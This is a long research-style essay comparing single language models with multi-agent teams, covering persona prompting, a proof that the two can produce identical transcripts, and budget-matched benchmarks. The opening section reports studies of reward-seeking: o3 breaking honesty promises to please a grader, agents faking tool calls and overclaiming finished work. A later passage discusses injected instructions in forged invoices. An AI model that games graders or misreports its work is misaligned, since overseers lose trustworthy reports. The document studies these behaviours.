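An experiment on o3 shows that training can make a model more responsive to what it thinks a grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took an early and a late version from an o3 training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other's, these preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

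| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's behaviour depended much more on its beliefs about the grader. On a wider set of coding tests, its tendency to side with the grader also grew during training, while its response to differences between users and developers changed little. It is therefore plausible that further training of this kind would produce more false reports if a model expected graders to prefer them. But Højmark and colleagues measured broken promises rather than false accounts of finished work, and they did not test the versions that OpenAI released.

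Their result also doesn't show which of the two explanations is right. A model could learn to follow the grader's preferences even if every reward in training had been correct, because following the grader and following the developer would have produced the same behaviour. That would be goal misgeneralisation. If the model later believed that a grader preferred confident reports, it would write them, just as it would if training had rewarded such reports. To tell the explanations apart, developers would need to search the training runs for false reports that had earned high rewards.

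Some details may appear simply because the model writes the usual text for the situation without comparing it with what it did. Language models learn from text written by people, and people who describe running a program often mention their computer. Nothing suggests that a grader would give o3 extra credit for mentioning a MacBook with 32 GB of memory. Similarly, the agents that approved a faulty proof wrote what a reviewer would normally write about a correct one. The other explanations remain possible, since a grader that could not detect the invention would have had no reason to penalise it.

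If models overclaim because they never learned from unfinished work, developers should add long tasks on which agents often fall short. But if the grader sees only the final report, those tasks would give the model more opportunities to earn a reward by overclaiming. The grader therefore needs evidence of what the agent did that the agent can't forge. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR into OpenAI agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents expected a grader to inspect their trajectories, and at least 96 of about 1,300 trajectories contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

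Penalising only false claims could also teach a model to leave things out, as Grok 4.6 often did. Yang and colleagues propose testing graders on three accounts of the same work: one that overstates it, one that is accurate, and one so cautious that it leaves out real achievements. All three should get the same score for the work, but only the accurate one should get full marks for the report.

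## One model speaking as a team of specialists

Researchers have published a rubric much like the bakery's imaginary one. In *The Multi-Persona Integration Pattern*, Schreiber, White and Schmidt (2025) described a patient with fatigue, shortness of breath, weight gain and raised blood sugar to five language models. They asked each model to answer as a general practitioner, a cardiologist, an endocrinologist and a nutritionist, and then to combine the advice into one plan. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 on each of eight criteria, including structural clarity, medical completeness and role fidelity (whether each specialist stays in role and gives advice from the right specialty).

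| | GPT-4 | Claude | DeepSeek | Gemini | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical completeness | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Role fidelity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Four models got full marks for role fidelity because they put each specialist's advice under its own heading, with little overlap. Meta's model lost two points because it wrote a single narrative. If an editor sorted its advice under four headings, with the diet under the nutritionist and the diabetes drug metformin under the endocrinologist, the role fidelity score would probably rise even though the patient would get the same advice.

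All eight criteria describe text, so a model without tools can satisfy them all. That is appropriate here, because the task was to write advice and nobody claimed that four agents took part. Schreiber and colleagues remark that Claude's answer reads "almost as if four different specialists each wrote their portion", which was the effect they wanted. But the score is not evidence of four separate assessments.

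The scores are also weak evidence that the personas improved the advice. Every model received the multi-persona prompt, and the method includes no ordinary prompt for comparison. GPT-4 was both the judge and one of the models being judged, and its answer was the baseline for the others.

### Solo Performance Prompting

The technique dates from at least 2023, when Wang, Mao and colleagues, in *Unleashing Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models*, introduced Solo Performance Prompting. A single model writes the whole exchange:

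1. It lists participants who could help with the task, such as experts or members of the intended audience.
2. Each participant makes an opening remark.
3. A leader drafts an answer, asks the others for criticism and revises the draft until they are all satisfied.

In one example, the user asked for a video game character's backstory that mentioned a Harry Potter spell, a beheaded character from *Game of Thrones* and the last song on Jay Chou's second album. With an ordinary prompt, the model left out the spell and gave the wrong song. With Solo Performance Prompting, it introduced a "Jay Chou Fan", who gave the right title, "An Jing", in its opening remark.

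The model had no outside source of information when it wrote the fan's remark. But writing the remark gave it a separate step in which to recall the title before starting the story, which may be why the answer improved. Wang and colleagues presented using only one model as an advantage, because running several would double or triple the cost.

They also scored the output rather than the role-play. In their main writing task, a story that correctly answers four of five trivia questions earns 0.8, regardless of how many experts the model invented while writing it. Unlike a measure of how faithfully the model plays its roles, this kind of score can show whether the personas help.

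### Expert tone and accuracy

Later experiments suggest that an expert persona changes how an answer sounds more reliably than it improves the content. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 questions with and without an expert role. When software picked a suitable role from a list of 38, a judge model rated the answers higher for depth of expertise (3.92 out of 5, compared with 3.64 without a role) and lower for clarity (4.55, down from 4.90). The judge's accuracy ratings hardly changed. The answers with roles were longer and had more caveats and technical terms. They did slightly better on requests for advice and worse on requests for an explanation.

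Those accuracy ratings came from a judge model. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) also used questions with known answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, a short expert persona lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 68.0%, and a long one lowered it to 66.3%. In one case, a model without a persona correctly calculated that the probability of two dice totaling at least 3 is 35/36. With a mathematics expert persona, the same model counted nine outcomes below 3, although there is only one.

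Personas raised scores on some tasks where a judge model rates the answer. According to Hu and colleagues, the science persona added no knowledge but led the model to structure its answers in a way that the judge rated higher. Personas can also change what a model does. On one test, a "safety monitor" persona raised the share of harmful requests that models refused from 53.2% to 70.9%.

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found less damage to accuracy. Across nine models and 27 tasks with known answers, expert personas helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of persona. The prompts were short, such as "You are an expert in math". This may explain some of the difference, since Hu and colleagues found that long descriptions did more harm. However, irrelevant details such as a persona's name or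 favourite colour could lower accuracy by almost 30 percentage points.

All three studies used older models, and the effects may be smaller in current ones. Still, a rubric that gives credit for an expert tone can score a persona's answers higher even when they are no more accurate.

### When one model and a team produce the same transcripts

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (Xu et al., 2026) proves a result which implies that, under certain conditions, there are no subtler signs of separate agents in the transcript for a careful judge to find beyond the headings.

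They define a workflow as a directed graph G = (N, E). N is the set of agents, and each agent has three parts:

n_i = (b_i, p_i, τ_i)

Here b_i is a language model, p_i is the system prompt that defines the agent's role, and τ_i is the agent's set of tools. E contains the connections between agents, including the conditions under which one passes work to another. A workflow is homogeneous if all its agents use the same model, b, as in most published systems. The bakery's planner and lawyer could be the same model with different prompts.

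Each step t of a homogeneous workflow goes as follows:

1. A routing rule reads the history so far, h_{t−1}, and selects the next agent, i_t, and any tool action, a_t.
2. The model receives that agent's prompt and the history, and writes a message, m_t.
3. If the step involves a tool, outside software runs it and returns a result, r_t.
4. The software adds the message and the result to the history, which becomes h_t.

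Now replace the agents with one model in a single conversation. At each step, a program gives it the prompt of whichever agent would have acted. Proposition 1 compares the two systems under three conditions:

- Tools always have the same effects when they receive the same inputs.
- The routing rule depends only on the visible history and the tool results.
- The model chooses its words by a deterministic rule, or both systems use the same random numbers.

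Under these conditions, the transcripts H_T after T steps have the same probability distribution:

H_T(single) =ᵈ H_T(multi)

The proof is by induction. Both systems start from the same task, so their histories are the same at step 0. Suppose each possible history after t − 1 steps has the same probability in both systems. Given any such history, the routing rule selects the same next role in both. The same model then receives the same prompt and history, so each possible message has the same probability in both systems. The tools also return the same results. Each possible history after t steps therefore has the same probability in both systems, and by induction this holds through step T.

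The same reasoning can be written as a product, with π for the routing rule:

P(H_T) = ∏ π(i_t, a_t | h_{t−1}) · b(m_t | p_{i_t}, h_{t−1}) · P(r_t | a_t, m_t, h_{t−1})

Each factor has the same value for the single model and the team. The third condition is stronger than necessary, because if each system draws its own random numbers, their individual transcripts will usually differ but the distributions of those transcripts will still be the same.

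This has a direct consequence for evaluation. Let g be any test that reads a transcript and returns 1 if it concludes that separate agents wrote it. Then

P(g = 1 | single model) = P(g = 1 | separate agents)

Everything in the transcript is equally likely whether a real team or a single model produced it, so a judge that recognises 90% of real teams will also mistake 90% of single models for teams. Its discrimination, in Mohammadi's sense, is zero, and neither a better judge nor more runs would help.

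A state check can't distinguish one model from a team of specialists either, since the same tool calls leave the same records. It could show that somebody changed the contract, but not that a separate lawyer agent did. To find out how many agents there were, an evaluator needs evidence from outside the transcript, such as the software's record of the agents it started.

### What breaks the equivalence

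The proof relies on both systems using the same model, prompt and history at every step. It fails when one of these differs.

Private contexts are one example. Suppose the bakery's lawyer sees the contract but not the planner's messages. In a single conversation, the model writes the lawyer's opinion after writing that the planner wants to renew, which may influence the opinion. A developer could hide the planner's messages during the lawyer's turns, but the model would then be working in two separate contexts, as two agents running the same model would.

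Agents can also use different models, which may answer the same prompt and history differently. Giving one model different prompts does not reliably reproduce these differences. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a paper on simulated societies of language models, warns that copies of one model may reach a consensus that reflects the model's bias.

Giving each role different tools does not by itself break the equivalence. Xu and colleagues' definition allows each role its own tools, and the single model can have the same restrictions if the software changes its tools along with its prompt. The equivalence fails if the single model always has every tool, because it could then make a payment during the planner's turn that only the bookkeeper should be able to make.

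A handoff in OpenAI's software meets the conditions if both agents use the same model, because the new agent receives the entire conversation by default. A single model that switched prompts and tools at the same point would then produce the same distribution of transcripts. The proposition does not cover Claude Code's sub-agents, which work in their own contexts. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (2026) points out that agents in practice also differ in their fine-tuning, the documents they retrieve and their past interactions.

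### How the single model performed

The program that Xu and colleagues tested differs slightly from the one in their proposition. It adds each role's prompt to the end of the conversation as if it were a user message. The instructions for earlier roles therefore stay in the model's input, whereas the proposition replaces them. The multi-agent systems in the comparison used separate calls without a shared memory. In one test, the single model's input averaged 3,269 tokens per problem, compared with 2,302 for the separate calls.

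The main experiments used GPT-4o mini and two kinds of workflow. AFlow is an earlier program that designs workflows automatically. OneFlow is Xu and colleagues' own version, which favours fewer agents with longer prompts. These are the average scores from three runs, out of 100:

| Benchmark | AFlow, separate agents | AFlow, single model | OneFlow, separate agents | OneFlow, single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
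| HumanEval (programming) | 90.1 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| MBPP (programming) | 78.8 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 93.6 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 55.6 | 53.8 | 53.4 | 54.1 |
| HotpotQA (questions) | 72.1 | 68.4 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| DROP (questions) | 83.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.7 |

On average, the single model scored 1.2 points lower than the separate agents with AFlow's workflows and 0.4 points higher with OneFlow's. These results support the claim that one model can do about as well on these tasks, but they do not confirm the proposition, which predicts no difference apart from chance. The 3.7-point gap on HotpotQA is far larger than the variation between runs, and the different contexts are a likely cause.

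The single model was also cheaper by the researchers' estimate. On HotpotQA, for example, the cost of AFlow's workflow fell from $1.44 to $0.53. But the researchers assumed that the model can reuse its computations for text it has already processed. When they measured running times with an open model, Qwen-3 8B, the single model was about as fast as the separate calls.

In a pilot study, Xu and colleagues combined GPT-4o mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The mixed team scored 85.5 on DROP, while the best Haiku-only workflow scored 87.5. On HotpotQA, the mixed team scored slightly higher, 75.1 to 74.7. Xu and colleagues stress that a program designed the mixed workflows and that people might design better ones.

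### The case for judging only the result

Someone who wants working code or a correct sum has little reason to care how many agents produced it. If a single model gives answers as good as a team's, the cheaper of the two is better. On this view, a test that penalised the single model for not being a team would be measuring the wrong thing.

A conversation between imaginary experts is not necessarily just for show, either. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, studied the reasoning that models write before they answer. On 8,262 problems, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B asked and answered their own questions, changed perspective and reconciled conflicting views more often than comparable models without reasoning training. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the length of the text.

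Kim and colleagues first tested whether the dialogue helps by changing a model's internal activity. They selected a feature, or pattern of activity, that tends to occur with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" in conversations. They amplified it in a small model derived from R1 while the model worked on 1,024 Countdown puzzles, which require combining given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and the reasoning became more conversational. Suppressing the feature lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

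However, amplifying the feature also made the model check its work more often, which could have improved its accuracy even if the dialogue had no effect. The gain also depended on which feature was amplified, since amplifying a random conversational feature raised accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than amplifying a random feature of another kind.

A training experiment by Kim and colleagues gives better evidence. They trained copies of two small models on correct solutions to the same problems, written either as a dialogue or as a monologue. They then trained all the copies on Countdown, rewarding correct answers and the right format. After 40 steps, the Qwen-2.5-3B model trained first on dialogues solved about 38% of the puzzles, compared with 28% for the one trained first on monologues. After 150 steps, the Llama-3.2-3B versions solved 40% and 18%, respectively.

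A Qwen model that had seen neither kind of solution eventually caught up with the dialogue version. It developed conversational habits even though its rewards didn't favour them. Dialogue probably helped these models learn, though the models were small and the tasks were simple.

If so, a single model may benefit from arguing with itself. The accuracy of the answers will show whether this helps in a particular system, so evaluators don't need to award separate points for a lively argument.

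Counting voices is a poor test for a team, because a judge that is good at telling human speakers apart can still find several in the output of one model. In the same research, Kim and colleagues had a judge model estimate how many people were speaking in transcripts of human debates without speaker labels. Its estimates closely followed the real numbers, with a rank correlation of 0.86. This method found five perspectives in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about a chemistry problem and seven in its attempt to rewrite one sentence.

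### The case for real independence

La Malfa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* that many current systems use the vocabulary of multi-agent research without its substance. In that field, which dates from the 1980s, an intelligent agent responds to its environment, takes initiative, and cooperates or competes with others. La Malfa and colleagues accept that language models can respond and take initiative. But developers usually script the cooperation by writing roles into prompts and having a central program decide which agent acts next. In several systems, the supposed collaboration amounts to a majority vote.

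They also object that the agents rarely work asynchronously, each at its own pace, as agents in the older research do. They found only 22 works that explicitly modelled or discussed this, and compare that with a collection of more than 1,400 papers on agents. This criticism may now apply more to how the systems are designed than to the models. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) reports that current models can handle concurrent subtasks and react to new events without special training.

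La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view that a central program and simple workflows are enough, and the large AI companies' own tools follow that approach. Misusing a technical term does not make an answer worse, so a good answer does not justify the term. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a team can outperform a single query without showing collective intelligence; it may simply have used more compute.

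The argument for separate agents is stronger when the user needs a check on somebody else's work. Suppose two reviewers examine the bakery's contract for a harmful clause. The chance that both miss it is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses | first missed)

If two reviewers each miss the clause 20% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will miss it 4% of the time. If the second reviewer has read the first one's approval and repeats its mistake 75% of the time, both will miss it 15% of the time. The patient in the medical study faces a similar problem. One model wrote all four specialists' sections, with the earlier ones in its context as it wrote the later ones, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent specialists.

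Separate permissions also matter for approvals. Suppose a forged invoice contains hidden instructions to pay it at once. If a single model both proposes payments and approves them in the bookkeeper's name, those instructions can influence both steps. The bakery could instead require approval from a second account that the first agent cannot use, so that the payment would wait for that approval whatever the first agent wrote.

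People who care only about results can reasonably reply that if a single model catches as many harmful clauses and forged invoices planted in a test as two separate agents do, it is just as good a check. This is persuasive for second opinions, because the share of errors a system catches is itself a result. It is less persuasive for permissions, because a test covers only the attacks that somebody thought of, while a restriction in the payment software also applies to the others. Even with the restriction, though, the second agent might judge poorly and approve a forged invoice.

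Xu and colleagues' proposition also limits what separate agents can offer. If two agents use the same model and see the same history, the second will approve a forged invoice exactly as often as a single model that switches roles, so it adds no independence. A customer who wants a second opinion should therefore ask whether the reviewer has a separate context and, preferably, a different model. A customer who needs a separate approval should ask which accounts each agent can use.

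## Comparing teams and single agents at equal and varied budgets

Developers often test whether agents that help one another get better results than one agent working alone by giving a team and a single agent the same tasks, but the team usually uses more computation. Five agents that answer a question and then revise their answers twice make 15 calls to the model, while a single agent may make only one. The single agent could also improve with more calls. If it answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and its errors are independent, the majority of five answers will be right 68% of the time without any collaboration. A team's higher score when it uses more computation therefore does not show that its agents gained anything from working together.

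### Samples, thinking and coordination

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, a method for making such comparisons fairer, sorts systems by what each call to the model can read:

- **More samples:** the model answers several times independently, and a fixed rule such as a majority vote combines the answers.
- **More thinking:** a single line of work continues for longer, and each call reads only that line's earlier output.
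- **More agents:** at least one call reads the output of another line of work.

Names and roles don't affect this classification. A model that writes the lines for a planner, a lawyer and a bookkeeper in one response is still a single agent thinking for longer.

An invented example from *PACE* shows how to separate the three. Three agents answer a question, read each other's answers, answer again and take a vote. The question is 400 tokens long and each answer is 100, so the first round uses 3 × 500 = 1,500 tokens. In the second round, each agent also reads two answers, which brings the cost to 3 × 700 = 2,100. The total of 3,600 tokens would pay for 7.2 single answers. For K agents and T rounds, the number of single answers that the team's tokens would buy is

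k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

where r is the answer's share of the tokens in a single call, here 100/500 = 0.2.

Suppose a single answer is right 60% of the time, a vote of three 68%, a vote that uses as many tokens as the team 72%, and the team 70%. The team's lead over the single answer has three parts:

0.70 − 0.60 = (0.68 − 0.60) + (0.72 − 0.68) + (0.70 − 0.72)

Drawing three samples instead of one accounts for 8 points, and the additional tokens could have added another 4. Coordination lowers the score by 2 points. A developer who compared the team only with a single answer would report a gain of 10 points.

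### Debate and majority voting

In multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Early papers reported that this improved reasoning, but many compared debate only with a single answer. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared it with a majority vote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculated from the paper's results that a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average across 14 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 71.5% for debate among five agents and 74.7% for a majority vote of five.

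The five votes were the debating agents' own first answers, so the debate and the vote started from the same answers. The debate used more computation and did worse on average. The median loss was only 0.8 points, however, and one model's fall from 99% to 76% on arithmetic accounts for about half of the average loss.

### Equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave teams and single agents the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses for intermediate reasoning. The limit did not include the prompt or the final answer. They used two sets of questions, FRAMES and MuSiQue, that require a model to connect several facts, and models from three families: Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5. They tested five team designs:

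- **Debate:** two agents answer, then criticise each other.
- **Sequential:** a planner divides the question into steps, and each worker passes its result to the next.
- **Roles:** two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic work in parallel.
- **Subtasks:** workers solve separate parts of the question in parallel.
- **Ensemble:** several workers answer independently, and a judge picks one answer.

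In the first four designs, another agent combines the results. The table gives the single agent's average accuracy and each team's difference from it in percentage points:

| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Debate | Sequential | Roles | Subtasks | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | +8.0 | +7.4 | +7.3 | +3.2 | −1.0 |
| 500 | 39.0% | −1.0 | −1.4 | −2.5 | −4.8 | −8.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | −3.0 | −3.9 | −3.7 | −4.9 | −8.5 |
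| 2,000 | 42.1% | −1.8 | −3.2 | −2.3 | −3.8 | −4.9 |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | −0.7 | −4.1 | −1.0 | −3.1 | −1.6 |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | −0.6 | −3.9 | −0.3 | −2.7 | −0.6 |

*PACE* averages the debate and sequential designs. On that average, teams lead the single agent by 7.7 points at 100 tokens, trail by 1.2 at 500, and trail by 2.3 to 3.5 from 1,000 upwards. At 100 tokens, the limit cut off the reasoning before it became useful in either kind of system, so the teams' lead there is weak evidence of how they would normally perform. At 10,000 tokens, three of the five designs were within a point of the single agent. For those three, the evidence supports "no benefit" better than "teams are worse".

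Equal limits did not lead to equal token use. With a limit of 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote roughly 220 to 290 thinking tokens as a single agent and 480 to 570 as a sequential team. The comparison therefore favoured the team, which still did worse. But the single agent left most of its budget unused, and its MuSiQue scores improved when Tran and Kiela asked it to consider different interpretations before answering.

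In an exception to the averages, debate with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue scored 3 to 5 points higher than the ordinary single agent at every limit from 500 tokens upwards. The single agent with the longer instructions closed much of this gap and was level with debate at 2,000 tokens.

### Why messages can lose information

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do at least as well. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the messages that the team produces from C. Since M depends on Y only through C, the data processing inequality from information theory gives

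I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The messages can lose information about the answer, but they cannot add any.

The lowest possible error rate with C is therefore no higher than with the messages M. Someone who has C can generate the same messages and apply the best method of answering from them, so C permits at least the same accuracy. This resembles the argument that a single model can simulate a team's transcript, but it concerns the accuracy of the best possible answer.

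Real models do not use their input perfectly. If a long or confusing context leaves the single agent with a degraded version of C, the inequality no longer guarantees that it has more information than the team. Workers that each handle one step may recover facts that the single agent missed.

Tran and Kiela tested this by damaging the input to Qwen3 on MuSiQue, with a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens. When they replaced 30% of the input with random words, the single agent was ahead. At 50% the gap narrowed, and at 70% the sequential team was clearly better. Replacing words with a mask symbol had a similar effect. But the single agent kept a small lead when they deleted 70% of the input, and it stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences. The team did best when the context had become hard to interpret, and a longer context was not enough to favour it.

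### Equal numbers of steps

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared nine models on tasks that require tools and several steps. They equalised the maximum number of steps and tested four team designs. In centralised teams a coordinator directs the others, in decentralised teams the agents talk directly to one another, and hybrid teams do both. Independent agents do not communicate, and the system simply joins their outputs together. These are average success rates for the single agents and for the best of the four designs:

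| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) |

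Choosing the best of four designs after seeing the results makes the teams look better than they are. Across all designs and benchmarks, the average relative change was −0.3%. The programming and command-line results are also uncertain because each model attempted only 20 tasks with each design.

The records of the runs suggest why finance and Minecraft differ so much. A financial question divides naturally into regulatory news, company filings and effects on operations, which three agents can research at the same time. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to the crafting, which was the only necessary work of the three.

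Kim, Gu and colleagues report that, under equal limits on steps, the teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as the single agents. Part of the finance gain could therefore come from reading more sources, which a single agent with more steps might also have done. The Minecraft result is easier to interpret because the teams used more tokens and still did much worse.

Kim, Gu and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to lower the score when a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. Tran and Kiela's results do not fit that pattern, because most of their single-agent scores were below 45% and teams had no general advantage at those scores either.

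Sajjadi Mohammadabadi attributes the difference to the tasks and to what each study equalised. One study used tool tasks with equal step limits, and the other used questions with equal thinking limits. This explanation is plausible but hard to test with the existing results, because the studies differed in both tasks and limits. To test it, researchers would need to run the same tasks under both kinds of limit. *PACE* also includes only the programming and command-line comparisons from Kim, Gu and colleagues, so its averages leave out the large gain in finance.

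### What an unequal comparison can show

Budgets can rarely be made perfectly equal, because a system uses thinking tokens, other tokens, money, time, independent samples and calls to outside tools, and equalising one can make another less equal. *PACE* therefore allows unequal budgets, depending on which system used more. It counts a team's advantage as real only if the single-agent system used at least as much of the chosen resource as the team. It rules out an advantage over the best single-agent system if any single-agent system used no more of that resource than the team and did at least as well.

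Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, provide results to which this rule applies. They ran six published team designs and a single agent on ten benchmarks, all with the older model GPT-4.1. The agents had equal step limits within each call, but a team could make several such calls. The last row comes from a separate experiment on GAIA, a set of 165 research tasks that require web searches, files and other tools. The conclusions concern tokens only:

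| Team | Accuracy, team and single agent | Tokens relative to the single agent | Benefit from coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoAgent | 79.7% and 76.7% | 1.27 × | Unresolved |
| ChatEval | 74.9% and 76.7% | 4.34 × | None overall |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% and 76.7% | 1.39 × | None overall |
| Jarvis | 69.3% and 76.7% | 0.36 × | Unresolved |
| CAMEL | 68.6% and 76.7% | 0.33 × | Unresolved |
| AutoGen | 67.9% and 76.7% | 0.49 × | Unresolved |
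| Jarvis on GAIA | 46.7% and 37.6% | 0.72 × | Positive |

EvoAgent beat the single agent in all three runs, but it spent more, and about two thirds of its lead came from one reasoning benchmark. Jarvis, in which a controller plans the work and hands it to other agents, provides the best evidence that a team helps. On GAIA, it solved 15 more tasks than the single agent with 28% fewer tokens. However, this was only one run, and Jarvis did much worse than the single agent on the other ten benchmarks.

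A team can also lose a correct answer that one of its members already found. Fu and colleagues compared the first expert's answer with the team's final answer on 371 mathematics problems from one ChatEval run. The team turned 36 correct answers into wrong ones and corrected only six wrong ones.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied the rule to 516 team results from nine studies. In 356 of them, a single-agent system did at least as well while using no more of a known resource. The team had an advantage in 51, and 109 were unresolved. These proportions don't show how often teams help, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits. In one of the studies, though, debate beat voting by 1.3 points, and a design in which a model combines several drafts beat voting by 2.7, at roughly comparable cost.

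Unequal tools can distort a comparison as much as unequal token budgets. In another of the nine studies, a team that experts had built for one benchmark scored 96.5%, compared with 57.0% for a vote of five. But the experts had given the team software designed for that task, so a fair test would give the single agent the same software.

### Whether the messages matter

Researchers can test coordination more directly by replacing the messages that agents send each other. In *PACE*, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, debated 250 multiple-choice questions for three rounds and answered 56.7% correctly. When each agent received messages about unrelated questions, accuracy was 55.0%. A vote of 16 samples scored 58.1% and used fewer tokens than the debate. These differences are too small to rank the methods, but the debate gained little or nothing from what the agents told each other.

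All five agents saw the same question, so their messages could not contain new evidence. A second task divided the evidence among them. Each agent saw facts that favoured the wrong candidate, plus some of the facts that favoured the right one. With debate, the agents chose the right candidate 18.2% of the time, better than with voting but below the 25% expected from guessing. A single agent that saw all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time. In 94% of cases, at least one agent left out a fact that it alone had received. Dividing the evidence makes useful communication possible, but the agents still have to share what they know, which stronger models may do better.

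### Specialists in medical panels

Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, argue that comparisons of medical teams need controls with equal computing resources, because a panel also brings more answers, longer contexts and more rounds of criticism. Their design separates some of these factors. For each case, a model first chooses one to five medical roles and writes an independent opinion for each, which then stay fixed. In the second stage, the roles review a joint report and a moderator revises it, for up to five rounds.

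The researchers calibrated a judge model against doctors' ratings and used it to score eight models on 190 published cases. With a structured format, the final reports scored higher than the main specialist's first opinion on all five criteria that applied to both. But the final reports drew on every opinion and on the review rounds, so this comparison does not equalise the budget. The gain could come from discussion, combining several opinions, or simply revising the text.

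Because the first opinions are fixed, researchers could add controls without regenerating them. A single call could combine the same opinions without discussion, and another version could let one model revise its report until it had used as many tokens as the panel. If the panel still wrote better reports than both, the discussion would be the more likely cause.

### When equal tokens are the wrong comparison

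A customer may care more about time than tokens. Suppose three collections of documents each take an agent 20 minutes to read. A single agent needs an hour, while three agents working in parallel need 20 minutes plus the time to combine their notes. If the deadline is in half an hour, the team is better even if it uses twice as many tokens. None of the nine studies in *PACE* held time equal, so they cannot show whether teams are faster.

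In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), tokens per agent on web development tasks were lowest with about eight agents. With more agents, both tokens per agent and total tokens rose. These results measure token use rather than quality or speed.

Long inputs can also favour a team, because each agent can read a part that fits comfortably in its context. In Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, agents that had to use sub-agents reported more of the planted defects. If a single agent's context cannot hold all the material, a larger token budget may not help unless the agent can also store notes and return to the documents.

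The evidence on tool-heavy tasks is mixed. Separate agents can run tools at the same time and keep their files apart, and Jarvis's result on GAIA supports using a team. But Kim, Gu and colleagues found that coordination overhead tended to do more harm as the number of tools increased. The number of tools probably matters less than whether the agents can use them independently. For example, two agents can search different archives at the same time, but they would interfere with each other if they both tried to edit and test the same line of code.

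Token counts are also a poor measure of cost when the models have different prices. A team that gives routine searches to a cheap model may use more tokens than a single expensive model and still cost less. In that case, the customer should compare scores at equal monetary cost.

### Varying the budget

A comparison at one budget can give the wrong impression. With 100 thinking tokens, Tran and Kiela's debating agents looked much better than a single agent, but at 1,000 they looked worse. Their ensemble trailed the single agent by 8.5 points at 1,000 tokens and by only 0.6 at 10,000. We would expect the gap to narrow like this if dividing a small budget leaves each agent too few tokens to reason with.

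Budget curves can test a claim about how a system works. If a vendor says that a lawyer agent finds problems in contracts, giving that agent more time to read should help it find more of them, up to a limit. The extra time should have little effect on how many invoice errors the system finds.

Imagine that the bakery tests three systems on 100 invented supplier folders. Each folder holds a contract with one harmful clause and a set of invoices with one billing error, both too specific to guess. All three systems present themselves as a planner, a lawyer and a bookkeeper:

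- The text-only system writes advice without opening the folder.
- The sampling system gives the whole folder to the same model several times and reports the problems that most of its answers mention.
- The divided system gives the contract to one agent and the invoices to another.

The bakery first changes the total budget and counts the share of all 200 errors that each system finds:

| Tokens per folder | Text-only | Sampling | Divided |
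|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2% | 40% | 30% |
| 20,000 | 2% | 52% | 50% |
| 40,000 | 2% | 58% | 68% |
| 80,000 | 2% | 59% | 80% |

The text-only curve is flat, the sampling curve rises and levels off, and the divided curve keeps rising. At 10,000 tokens, the sampling system looks best. But the divided system's rise does not yet show that its specialists do different work, because a single agent that read more of each folder could produce the same curve.

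The bakery therefore returns to 40,000 tokens and gives another 20,000 to one specialist at a time:

| System | Extra tokens for | Harmful clauses found | Billing errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
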